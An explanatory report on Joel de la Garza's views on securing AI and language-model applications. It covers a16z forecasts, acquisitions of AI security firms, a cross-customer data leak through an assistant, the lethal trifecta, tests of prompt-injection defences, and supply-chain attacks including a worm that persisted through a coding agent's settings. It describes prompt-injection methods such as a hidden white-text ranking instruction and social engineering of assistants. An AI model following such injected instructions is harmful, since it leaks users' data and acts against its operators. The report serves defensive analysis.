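# Joel de la Garza on securing AI models and language-model applications in enterprises

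## 2024: Who would sell security for language models

Joel de la Garza is a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), where he works on information security investments. Before that he spent years working for companies that buy security products. a16z's profile, *Joel de la Garza*, lists Citigroup from 2007 to 2013, where he was global head of threat management and cyber intelligence, then Box, a cloud storage company that went public while he was its chief security officer. He also ran incident response for Deutsche Bank. In his first job at Citigroup, according to the Alumni Society's *Joel de la Garza*, he was responsible for the security technology of a consumer business with more than 150,000 employees and hundreds of millions of customer accounts. At a16z he works closely with the security companies Adaptive Security, Socket, Doppel, Lumos, Eclypsium and Truffle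 Security.

Since April 2024, de la Garza has spoken and written about the security problems companies face when they use AI, mostly in articles with a16z colleagues and in conversations with founders, some of whom the firm has funded. So for each claim, it matters who was speaking and what a16z owned.

A language model, or LLM, produces text, code or instructions from the text it receives. A user can give it a forty-page supplier contract, ask how to end the contract early, and get back a paragraph with the notice period. The model takes in the contract and the question as one run of text, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, text in the model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. For example, if a company uses a model to rank job applications, an applicant could add a line in white type on a white page telling the model to rank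 them first, and the model may well comply.

Data leakage occurs when confidential information reaches someone who has no right to it, through either what users type into a model or what the model returns. It can happen without an attacker, as when an engineer pastes unreleased source code into a public chatbot. A company's internal assistant also leaks data if it answers a question about bonuses with a passage from someone else's personnel file.

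### The April 2024 forecast

a16z's *Navigating the Impact of Generative AI on Enterprise Security* (2024) is an interview with de la Garza and Zane Lackey, a general partner at the firm. The editors ran the two men's answers together without saying who gave which, so everything in it is a joint view. As they saw it, most companies were in their first year of deploying applications built on language models, and it was hard to tell where the security products would fit.

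Lackey and de la Garza guessed that the market would develop much as cloud security had. A company that rents computing from Amazon or Microsoft ends up with tools that scan its systems for known weaknesses and tools that check who is making a request and what that person may do. It may also have data-loss prevention tools, which watch for confidential data leaving its systems. The two expected similar layers of security around language models, but left open whether specialist vendors or the big cloud and model providers would sell most of them.

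Lackey and de la Garza were much firmer about prompt injection. They said security problems are "existential to the product" for companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those companies would have to deal with prompt injection themselves or build a solution into the application architecture, and would not leave such a critical job to third parties. Lackey and de la Garza pointed to Microsoft, whose hosted version of OpenAI's models had won over enterprises largely because it came with the same controls as the rest of Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

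Their precedent was the cloud service broker, which sat between a company and its cloud services and offered one place to buy and manage them. Many firms once wanted to be brokers. Then the cloud providers absorbed the brokers or added the same functions to their own products, which left standalone brokers with little to sell.

This argument is incomplete because a model maker may badly need to solve a problem and still be unable to, and prompt injection has proved hard to solve. The model maker also does not fully control the outcome, because the harm an injected instruction can do depends on which files and tools an application connects to the model, and the customer usually decides that.

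The history of cloud security is also less tidy than the story of the brokers suggests. Wiz, a cloud security company, stayed independent until Alphabet, Google's parent company, completed its purchase for $32 billion in March 2026, according to Software Strategies Blog (2026). A cloud provider did eventually absorb it, as the precedent suggests, but Alphabet would not have paid that much for an irrelevant product. Lackey and de la Garza had reason to know about Wiz, since a16z had announced its backing of the company by May 2024, using the phrase "the next iconic cybersecurity platform".

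In the interview, Lackey and de la Garza also said that chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives responsible for a company's security, were talking to experts and holding off on purchases. The CISOs wanted to learn how their staff used generative AI, which uses would reach production, and how the security team could support those uses. For many, the first practical aim would be to keep sensitive data out of the models. They were also wary because vendors had spent years labeling ordinary products "AI". Lackey and de la Garza cited no survey; this was their impression as investors who regularly talk to CISOs. Their account is consistent with Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, an analysis from autumn 2025 that told CISOs to start by finding out where people in the company were using generative AI, and with which data.

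In the interview, buyers' hesitation prompted a comparison between designing security for language models in 2024 and creating a firewall (the device that filters traffic at the edge of a network) before anyone had built the network. Security designers first have to see how people build with the models.

Lackey and de la Garza took a different view of a neighbouring market, AI tools for security teams. They thought established security vendors would have the advantage if such products mainly generated alerts or filtered out false ones, because those vendors already held the data. A month later, in the podcast *How to Think About Foundation Models for Cybersecurity* (Lackey, de la Garza and Harris, 2024), de la Garza explained why this data is scarce. He said the companies with the most incidents have the best training data but are the least willing to share it. Of the 20,000 incidents a large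 organisation might have in a year, he said, probably half "would make a really juicy New York Times story". The only start-up recommended by name in the April interview, as an answer to AI-made impersonation, was Doppel, one of the companies de la Garza works with.

The 2024 forecast was that established security vendors would have an edge in AI tools for defenders, while model makers would handle the defence of the models.

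### The kill-chain essay of September 2025

Seventeen months later, the two men and a third a16z colleague returned to absorption and presented it as a general rule. In *Breaking the Cybersecurity Kill Chain with AI*, Aubakirova, de la Garza and Lackey (2025) argue that product categories in security rarely last. Defenders add a new tool for each new wave of attacks, until a technical advance lets one product do the work of several.

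Their main example is the firewall. In the 2000s, a company ran a firewall, an intrusion detection system, an intrusion prevention system, a remote-access gateway and a web filter as separate tools. Then custom chips became fast enough to inspect traffic at full network speed, which let vendors combine these tools into what they called the next-generation firewall. On laptops and servers, antivirus, anti-malware and host intrusion prevention similarly merged into a single category, endpoint detection and response.

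If the labels are temporary, a buyer needs another way to judge a product. Aubakirova and colleagues take one from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which in 2011 adapted the military idea of a kill chain to computer intrusions. An intruder has to scout the target, deliver something harmful (such as a phishing email), get a foothold, control it from outside, and move to other machines before reaching anything worth stealing. Defenders can break the chain at any link, and the earlier they break it, the less damage they suffer. Aubakirova and colleagues would ask which link each product breaks, and how much faster defenders break it with the product than without it. Two start-ups that share a label may not compete, because one stops phishing emails and the other detects intruders moving inside the network.

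That test is sensible, but it also suits a firm with money in several security start-ups. The essay recommends it both to security teams and to investors deciding where to put their money. The essay does not discuss prompt injection, which does not fit neatly into the chain. If an assistant can both read and send a user's mail, one message with hidden instructions could serve as delivery, foothold and theft at once.

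The 2025 essay also differs from the 2024 interview on who does the absorbing. In the interview, it was the owner of the infrastructure, first the cloud provider and then, by analogy, the model maker. In the essay, it is whoever turns a technical advance into a platform, which for firewalls and endpoint products was largely the security industry itself. The two accounts suggest different buyers for the companies that protect language models.

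### Who bought the specialists

Forrester listed eight such purchases in the eighteen months to autumn 2025. The prices below are Forrester's. The dates come from Security Careers Help's *The Great AI Security Gold Rush*, except Pangea's, which comes from Software Strategies Blog.

| Start-up | Buyer | Announced | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | August 2024 | about $500 million (estimate) |
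| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | $650 million |
| Apex Security | Tenable | May 2025 | about $105 million |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | August 2025 | about $250 million |
| Aim Security | Cato Networks | September 2025 | $300–350 million |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | September 2025 | $180 million |
| Lakera | Check Point | September 2025 | about $300 million |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | September 2025 | $260 million |

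The prices are uncertain. Security Careers Help gives a price of about $400 million for Robust Intelligence, and Software Strategies Blog estimates about $500 million for Protect AI. Forrester's figures, taken at face value, total roughly $2.5 billion. The list also leaves out some deals, such as the purchase of Invariant Labs by Snyk, a vendor of security tools for developers, in June 2025.

Every buyer in the table sells security or networking products, and none is a model maker of the kind Lackey and de la Garza had in mind. Yet several of the start-ups did work described in the 2024 interview as a job for model makers. Robust Intelligence sold protection against prompt injection, and Lakera sold guardrails, which are filters that check what goes into and comes out of a model while it runs. Forrester says that older security tools did not handle prompt injection or AI-specific leakage,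 and that vendors chose to buy the missing expertise. It adds that no large vendor wanted to be the only one without an AI security pitch. The sales are evidence of demand, but only weak evidence that the products work. Sander Schulhoff, a researcher who ran the first prompt-injection competition, says in Lenny's Newsletter's *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)* that the guardrails that companies are buying do not work.

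The clearest example of a model maker buying a security company came on March 9, 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that it would acquire Promptfoo. Promptfoo's software attacks a customer's AI application during development and reports weaknesses such as prompt injection, data leaks and misuse of the application's tools. OpenAI said that more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 relied on it. OpenAI planned to build the testing into Frontier, its platform for creating and running agents, which are language models that can use tools to take actions. The acquisition is close to what Lackey and de la Garza had predicted, that a model maker would build a specialist's product into its own architecture. It doesn't match the prediction exactly, because a testing tool finds vulnerabilities before launch and does not stop attacks on a live system.

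De la Garza's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, was also a seller in the deal. It had led Promptfoo's $5 million seed round and then joined a second round led by Insight Partners, which the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, described in *Promptfoo Raises $18.4M Series A to Build the Definitive AI Security Stack*. OpenAI did not disclose what it paid, but Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) cites an earlier valuation of $119 million. The investment is a little at odds with the forecast. Promptfoo's pitch was that security depends on the application layer, "where the model meets the real world", and a firm that fully expected model makers to deal with the problem alone would have had less reason to fund it.

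Anthropic followed in October 2026 by acquiring Opaque Systems, whose technology lets AI systems use sensitive data while the underlying hardware keeps that data protected (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*). The technology is relevant to data leakage but does not address prompt injection. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Kovacs, 2026) lists Cohere, another model maker, among the companies that announced significant security deals the same month.

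Acquisitions are a biased test of the claim about model makers, however, because a list of deals omits defences that a company builds in-house. In September 2026, for instance, Anthropic introduced its own system for business customers, which combines a promise to retain none of their data with automated monitoring for misuse, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. The deals show that security vendors expected customers to want more protection than the model makers supplied, but not that model makers left the work to others.

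The vendors kept making acquisitions in 2026. In April, Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Koi, which secures coding agents on employees' machines, and said it would also buy Portkey. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* puts the price of Koi at over $400 million. In May, Akamai agreed to pay about $205 million for LayerX, and Check Point took over the staff and technology of Deepchecks, according to SecurityWeek's *M&A Tracker* (2026). Fortinet bought Virtue AI in August, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security* (2026). CrowdStrike followed in November with deals for Fiddler AI and Dreadnode, at a combined price of $495 million according to Deutscher (2026), *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*.

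The latest and largest of these purchases came in December 2026, when F5 agreed to pay about $700 million for Zenity. Zenity's software maps the agents on a corporate network and checks each action they take against the customer's rules. In *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*, Deutscher (2026) gives the example of an agent that can modify a database when its task only requires reading it. Zenity can flag the excess permission, block a single action or shut the agent down.

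F5 had bought CalypsoAI only fifteen months earlier, and said it needed Zenity for uses that its existing technology did not cover. Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Check Point and Cisco, four of the eight buyers on Forrester's list, also bought again in 2026, and much of what they bought deals with agents. This is decent support for the remark about the firewall and the network. Vendors bought products that filtered prompts, then had to buy again when customers went on to build agents. But following the remark as advice would have cost founders money, because those who built the firewall early sold it for between $105 million and $650 million.

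Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, expects larger platforms to absorb more AI security products. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, he calls standalone prompt-injection detection a product "on borrowed time" and says it will become part of network gateways and the model providers' own guardrails. He thinks model scanning will also become a feature of larger platforms, and that this is already happening to identity products for agents: in 2026 Cisco bought Astrix, 1Password bought Apono and Check Point bought Cyata. Forrester also expected AI-specific data-loss prevention to arrive as part of existing security suites. Lackey and de la Garza had listed these layers in 2024, so the comparison with cloud security has held up well.

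Their answer on who would own the layers has held up less well. Of the start-ups named here, security and network vendors bought twenty and model makers bought two. Anaconda, a developer-platform company that is neither, bought Enkrypt AI, as SecurityInfoWatch reported in *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). This count covers only prominent deals, but the margin is wide. Care's bet for a category that survives as a product is software that determines, while an agent is running, what it may do and on whose behalf. Some investors seem to agree that there is room for an independent company here. In September 2026 HiddenLayer raised $100 million, partly to secure coding agents as they run, according to Arghire (2026), *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*.

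## Late 2025: Prompt injection, data leaks and what an agent may access

In late 2025 de la Garza twice described an AI assistant that showed one company's data to another. He first told the story on a podcast with Ian Livingstone, chief executive of Keycard, a start-up that controls what AI agents can access. a16z originally released that episode, *Keycard* (2026), in October 2025. He told the story again in December to Ian Webster, chief executive of Promptfoo, in *Why social engineering now works on machines*.

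A software provider had added an assistant that let customers ask questions about the data the provider held for them. The assistant refused when a user asked for another company's data by name, but when the user asked for "my report", it returned data from one other customer after another.

De la Garza's two accounts differ on whose incident it was. He described it to Livingstone as something he had heard about, probably the first agent security incident to reach him, and used General Electric as his example of a name the assistant would refuse. He told Webster that "we had our first security incident with gen AI as a firm", and that the data users could ask about included a16z's own portfolio positions. The other details match so closely that this is almost certainly one incident. If the second account is right, he was closer to the incident, and other customers may have seen a16z's data,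 a possibility he did not address. He did not name the provider, and nobody has published a root cause.

### A refusal and a limit

De la Garza told Livingstone that this was a problem of authentication and authorization, which means establishing who is making a request and deciding what they may do. He did not elaborate, so the explanation below is inferred from how such software usually works.

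Providers of business software often keep every customer's records in one database, with a label on each record for the customer who owns it. Suppose an employee of one customer, Alder, signs in and asks the provider's AI assistant for a report belonging to another customer, Birch. The model refuses because its instructions forbid discussing other customers and the request names one. Then she asks for "my report". Nothing in that wording triggers a refusal, so the model requests a report from the database. If the assistant uses a master account that can read every record, and the database request doesn't include Alder's label, the database returns the first report it finds. That report may belong to Birch or another customer, and it may change from one request to the next.

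On this reading, the only protection was the model's reaction to a name. The database can enforce the limit instead. The software identifies the employee's company, Alder, from the sign-in and attaches it to every database request, where the model cannot change it. A request for "my report" then returns Alder's report. A request for Birch's report returns nothing, even if the model ignores its instructions or the employee persuades it to. *AI Agents Security*, a blog post on this "on behalf of" approach, recommends it over trying to control the model's behavior.

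Another possible cause is that the software mixed up its users' sessions and attached Birch's label to Alder's request. The database would then have applied Birch's permissions to Alder's request. Passing on the user's permissions contains the failure only if the software has identified the right user.

Webster told de la Garza that he heard about this kind of failure most. He regards prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) as techniques, and thinks the damage depends on what they expose. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly argues that a valid credential may get an agent into a system but does not determine what the agent may do there, so security teams must verify on whose behalf it acts.

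De la Garza used the same leak to introduce two products, and a16z had invested in the companies behind both. He told Livingstone that the incident had immediately brought him to mind, and he asked Webster whether such leaks were Promptfoo's "bread and butter". a16z released the Keycard episode on October 22, 2025, one day after announcing its investment in the company in a post that de la Garza co-signed. Sacra puts Keycard's total funding at $38 million, including a $30 million round led by Acrew Capital in which a16z took part. a16z had backed Promptfoo before OpenAI agreed to buy it.

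Promptfoo's tests might well have caught the leak before launch. But if the reconstruction is right, the provider could have prevented it without either product, because separating customers' data in a shared database was ordinary practice before language models existed. The incident is good evidence that access control matters, but much weaker evidence that agents need a new kind of access control.

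### The lethal trifecta

Nobody attacked the assistant in de la Garza's story. When an attacker uses prompt injection, limiting the assistant to its user's permissions is no longer enough. An email assistant that reads a malicious message is still allowed to open the inbox, because its user is.

When de la Garza asked which flaws companies should look for in agents, Webster brought up the "lethal trifecta", a term from Simon Willison, the software developer who also coined "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) describes an agent as vulnerable when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An email assistant can have all three, since it can read a private inbox, receive messages from strangers, and forward emails to others.

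Companies can easily miss one of the ingredients. Webster pointed out that untrusted content includes web pages and stored documents as well as what users type, and that a chat window can send data to an outside server just by displaying an image from it. He had encountered the combination in 2023 at Discord, where he worked on an assistant for 200 million users that could read channel history that might be private, search the web and show images.

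Willison says vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route through which data could leave. An employee who connects several tools to an agent has no vendor to do that, and he advises avoiding the combination altogether.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

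- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all of them should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. "Change state" covers acts such as deleting a file or making a payment, which Willison's version leaves out because it deals only with data theft. Meta's email assistant could follow the rule by reading mail only from trusted senders, working without real private data, or asking a person to check messages before they go to new recipients, but each option makes it a worse email assistant.

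Willison welcomed the rule, but in an addition to *New prompt injection papers* he objected that Meta's diagram marks combining untrusted input with the ability to change state as safe, although that combination can do harm even without access to private data. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the older principle of giving a program only the access it needs, and warns that users may approve actions blindly.

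a16z's *Why Social Engineering Now Works on Machines* (2025), the firm's own summary of the Webster episode, presents the provider's leak as the trifecta in action. De la Garza's account doesn't support that very well. The leak fits only if the customer's own question counts as untrusted input and the answer on the screen counts as the way out.

### What is old and what is new

Much of this was familiar to de la Garza. He told Webster that when a platform is new, security comes at the end of development because everyone is moving too fast to think about it. Early cloud customers, for example, left storage open for anyone to read. He guessed that AI would get through in one year what had taken the cloud ten.

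He also compared Promptfoo with SATAN, an early security scanner by Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema. SATAN connected to a server and checked it for known weaknesses, such as guessable logins. Promptfoo generates conversations to suit the application it is testing instead of following a fixed list, and may send 30 or 50 harmless messages before requesting something it shouldn't get. A human tester who is refused at the twelfth message has to start over, while Promptfoo can hold 30,000 conversations with one target. These are Webster's figures for his own product, but they explain why testers would want to automate the work.

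De la Garza was amazed that there are now "computers that persuasion can work on". Webster said that the most successful approach is often plain social engineering, such as claiming that the manager is out and a client is waiting. But he added that for this to work, the company must already have got its access control wrong. If the database releases only Alder's report, a story about an absent manager will not get Birch's.

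The other change he describes is harder to dismiss. Intruders used to search stolen data for strings such as passwords or Social Security numbers. De la Garza told Livingstone that with a model, they can ask whether the chief executive cheated on taxes. Ordinary permissions help less here, because an employee may be allowed to open each of 5,000 documents, and the company may have been relying on nobody ever reading them all.

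### Permissions for a single task

Livingstone wants to tie an agent's permissions to the task. Most companies grant access according to a person's role, so de la Garza, as a partner, can see the finances of many companies. If he asks an agent to compare two of them, Livingstone argues, it should get only those two companies' figures. De la Garza would control that access, and whoever holds the data would add its own rules and check that he had made the request.

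Keycard sells a way of doing this. *Investing in Keycard* (Lackey, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company's credentials prove which agent is asking, what it may do and for whom. According to AI Engineer's *Identity and access management for AI agents*, the permissions can narrow as one agent passes work to another, and the credentials expire when the session closes.

In one of Livingstone's examples, a developer asks an agent to solve a problem. The agent reads the company's live database, then runs a web search and includes some customer data in the query. Checking only the developer's permissions would allow both steps, because the developer had the right to use both the database and the browser. A permission for the task could instead allow the database and withhold the browser.

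It is difficult to work out what each task requires. De la Garza asked whether a reasoning model would eventually make these decisions. Livingstone thought one would, combined with fixed rules, because he saw no other way to handle the volume. But an attacker could try to manipulate that model too. Asking the user instead is also unreliable, because people get into the habit of clicking "always allow" without reading. Livingstone calls the missing layer of control "mission" in Tessl's *The Background Check You Can't Run on an AI Agent* (2026), an August interview that also mentions this habit.

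De la Garza told Livingstone that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data, had not really solved any of the problems it was meant to solve and was probably security professionals' biggest worry. He objected specifically to employees running MCP on their own machines with credentials for live company systems. Livingstone added that companies often cannot tell whether a request comes from an employee or from the employee's agent.

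The first part of that criticism is too harsh, since MCP's purpose was to give models access to tools, and Livingstone himself said that it had the most adoption and was here to stay. The security complaint is better founded. Willison blames MCP for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources, and cites a GitHub MCP server that alone supplied all three parts of the trifecta. It is less clear how far MCP had reached company products in late 2025. De la Garza had the impression that people used it for prototypes and built something else for production, and Webster called it "fairly aspirational" in large enterprises, though with plenty of grassroots use. De la Garza also has an interest in the credentials problem, which he discussed in November 2025 with the head of Truffle Security, one of the companies he works with, in a16z's *TruffleHog Creator*.

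### How well the defences hold

Many companies try to stop prompt injection with filters that look for malicious instructions, or rely on the model's training to make it ignore them. These defences do badly against attackers who adapt after failed attempts. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) describes how fourteen researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. The researchers got past most of them more than 90% of the time, and the 500 people in a competition with a $20,000 prize fund defeated all twelve.

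Later work supports this, though with smaller numbers. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive attacks on a small open model succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 21.7% for fixed attacks, averaged over several defences. Part of that gap may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 already known to be vulnerable.

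Models are more resistant to prompt injection than those figures might suggest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

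A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring when attackers can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures from a separate test of Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time, so some of the tasks evidently held up well. Even so, 63% is too high for any company to accept. The model makers have so far reduced prompt injection without fixing it, contrary to what de la Garza and Lackey expected in 2024, and OpenAI has said it is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

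De la Garza mentioned SQL injection, an older attack in which hostile input to a database runs as a command. Developers solved this by setting the command's structure before adding the user's input. Narisetty and colleagues explain that this solution doesn't work for prompt injection because ordinary language lacks the grammar that separates instructions from data in database commands.

Filters may still be worth using as one layer among several. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining detectors that work on different principles, so that an attacker has to evade all of them at once. Willison criticizes products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because in web security he considers 95% "very much a failing grade".

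Checks outside the model have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks meant to extract secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that held used ordinary application code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That is encouraging, but the test favoured this kind of check because the researchers had planted the secrets and could tell the code what to look for. In real use, the leaked data might be another customer's report, which is much harder for code to recognise.

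Other designs control what the agent can do. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text out of the agent's plan. It also tags each piece of data with its source and permitted readers, and checks the tags before the agent uses a tool. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injections of the kind it was built to stop succeeded. It processed nearly three times as much text.

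Progent is closer to Livingstone's proposal, because it checks every use of a tool against rules that a model writes for the task. Narisetty and colleagues tested it three times with a small open model:

| | No defence | Progent | Progent, attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adapting attacker targeted the model that writes the rules, the apparent weak point in Livingstone's scheme, and failed. But Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may have been weak, and they did not try the strongest known methods. They also work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds its own security tools on this principle. With this defence, the agent finished far fewer tasks, and each task took about fifteen times as many calls to a model. De la Garza had asked Livingstone how many tokens (the units of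 text that models process) such a system would consume, and these results suggest it would consume a great many.

Limits work best when someone can say in advance what the agent should never do, such as show Birch's report to Alder. They work less well when the agent's action has to depend on untrusted content. If a user tells an agent to read an email and put any meeting it proposes in the calendar, the stranger who wrote the email is supposed to influence what the agent does. CaMeL asks the user to approve the step, but an attacker can then try to manipulate the user. Such limits also miss an injected instruction that only makes a summary misleading, because the agent takes no forbidden action.

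## Software supply chains, from the XZ backdoor of 2024 to the Axios attack of 2026

Most of the code in a modern program comes from outside the team that builds it. Developers of JavaScript applications that fetch data from the web often add a package called Axios to their dependencies, the outside software a program needs to run. An installer downloads Axios from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages (Python's is PyPI), along with the packages that Axios needs and the packages those need in turn. *Et Tu, Agent?* (2026), by de la Garza, Aubakirova and Lackey, reports that the median JavaScript project on GitHub has 755 of these indirect dependencies. The software supply chain is all this outside code, plus the tools and accounts used to build a program.

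Security teams usually check dependencies against a database of known flaws. This works for accidental flaws. When someone finds a bug in version 2.3 of a package, the database lists it, and everyone who runs that version gets a warning. A backdoor, a hidden way in that an attacker plants on purpose, has no entry until someone discovers it.

In early 2024 an attacker who had spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression package on most Linux systems. A few weeks after the backdoor was discovered, de la Garza discussed it with Feross Aboukhadijeh, the founder of Socket, a company partly owned by a16z that scans packages for malicious code. In *Securing the Software Supply Chain with LLMs* (Aboukhadijeh, de la Garza and Harris, 2024), both men expected language models to help defenders.

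Aboukhadijeh said that most attacks were far cruder than the one on XZ. Typically, someone adds five lines to the end of a file to send the user's secrets to the attacker. He saw hundreds of such packages a week, and "literally no one looked". Socket could not pay people to read all open-source code, so it filtered packages cheaply, passed the rest to language models, and had people read whatever the models flagged as risky.

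Despite the old adage that attackers always win, De la Garza thought things could get "markedly better" if defenders deployed 10,000 agents, each about as good as an intern or a junior analyst. He argued that many attackers have tighter budgets than defenders do.

By April 2, 2026, when he, Aubakirova and Lackey published *Et Tu, Agent?*, de la Garza was much less optimistic. They wrote that over the past year, coding agents had begun adding dependencies faster than people could review them, and attackers had learned to spread from one package to many within days.

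### Axios and TeamPCP

An attack on Axios two days earlier prompted the article. Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of Axios, wrote a post-mortem of the break-in, which Solar Designer (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack*. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company, invited Saayman to a convincing Slack workspace, and then held a video call with him. During the call, he was told that something on his computer was out of date. The supposed update he installed was a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the machine, and it gave the attackers his npm credentials.

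The attackers published two releases of Axios whose main change was one new dependency, plain-crypto-js. According to Socket's *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (2026), the package looked like a well-known encryption library, but on installation it ran a script that identified the operating system, downloaded a matching trojan and erased its own traces.

The timeline below combines accounts from Saayman, Socket, VentureBeat and eSentire's *Examining the Blast Radius from the Axios npm Supply Chain Compromise*. Times are in UTC.

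| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| March 30, 05:57 | Attackers publish a harmless plain-crypto-js |
| 23:59 | They publish the malicious version |
| March 31, 00:05 | Socket's scanner flags it |
| 00:21 | First bad Axios release |
| 89 seconds later | First infection seen by Huntress, a security company |
| About 01:00 | Second bad release; users begin reporting the attack, and the attackers delete the reports |
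| 01:46 | Joe Desimone of Elastic, a software company, warns the public |
| 03:15 | npm removes both releases (03:25 in eSentire's account) |

Huntress' *axios npm Compromise* counts at least 135 laptops, servers and other devices that contacted the attackers' server. Sophos' *Axios npm package compromised to deploy malware* reports widespread impact by 01:00, though Sophos had seen no further activity by the attackers when it published. Google attributed the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated North Korean group. According to Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack*, Google based this on similarities to the group's earlier malware and on shared infrastructure.

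These reports support most of what de la Garza and colleagues wrote about Axios, except for one number. They wrote that the malware on the 135 devices contacted its server within 89 seconds of installation, but 89 seconds is the time between the release and the first infection Huntress observed. They gave no source for their guess of tens of thousands of installations, but it is plausible because a package with 100 million downloads a week averages about 1.8 million in three hours.

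They considered a campaign called TeamPCP more consequential than Axios. By their account, it began when an attacker exploited a badly configured build process to steal an access token from Trivy, a free vulnerability scanner. The attacker then replaced the code behind nearly all of Trivy's version labels, so that the scanner stole passwords and tokens from the companies running it. A worm used the stolen npm tokens to publish malicious updates to more than 66 packages. In eight days the campaign reached five distribution systems, including npm, PyPI and the extension store for a popular code editor.

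Huntress independently confirms the outline, from the compromise of Trivy to the worm that used stolen tokens. *I Handed Claude Code the Keys*, a developer's post on CoderLegion, describes another wave in May 2026, which hit more than 170 packages and which researchers attributed to TeamPCP. The worm in that wave added itself to the start-up settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that it would run again whenever the developer opened a session.

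So the claim about attackers holds up well, although self-spreading npm worms were not new in 2026. Huntress dates one, Shai-Hulud, to September 2025. The Axios and Trivy attacks provide little evidence for the claim about agents, because the Axios attackers fooled a person and the Trivy attackers exploited a badly configured build process. The closest thing to a link is that Socket found two packages based on OpenClaw, an open-source AI tool, that had probably picked up the bad Axios release automatically.

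### What coding agents install

De la Garza and colleagues cited a study of 117,000 dependency changes in which agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities "50% more often than humans". The study, *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026), covers 2,807 popular GitHub projects. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a vulnerable version 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. The 50% figure is correct, but the absolute difference is about eight more vulnerable choices per thousand.

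The study's other results are worse for agents. Fixing an agent's bad choice required a new major version, which can break the program, in 36.8% of cases, compared with 12.9% for people. Agents also introduced 924 vulnerable dependencies and fixed 826, while people introduced 659 and fixed 1,975. Singla and colleagues warn that they don't know whether the two groups were doing the same tasks. Their totals suggest they weren't, since people's submissions averaged nearly ten dependency changes each and agents' submissions averaged fewer than two.

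The study counts flaws that were already public when someone proposed the change, and an ordinary database check can catch those. It provides no evidence on whether agents are more likely than people to install a planted backdoor like the one in the Axios attack.

Language models sometimes tell developers to install packages that do not exist. An attacker can register one of these invented names, put malware under it and wait for a model to recommend it again. This technique is called slopsquatting. De la Garza and colleagues wrote that nearly 20% of AI-recommended packages were fabrications, and that 43% of the invented names "appeared consistently across queries".

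These numbers come from *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), for which Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. A figure near 20% therefore mostly describes open models. The newest model in the study dated from mid-2024. Socket had itself reported the split between commercial and open models, and a rate of 3.59% for the best model, GPT-4 Turbo.

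The 43% figure covers only repeats of the same prompt. IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025) explains that the researchers took 500 prompts that had already produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases, the name came back every time. This helps an attacker, who needs names that recur, but it does not mean that different prompts lead to the same name.

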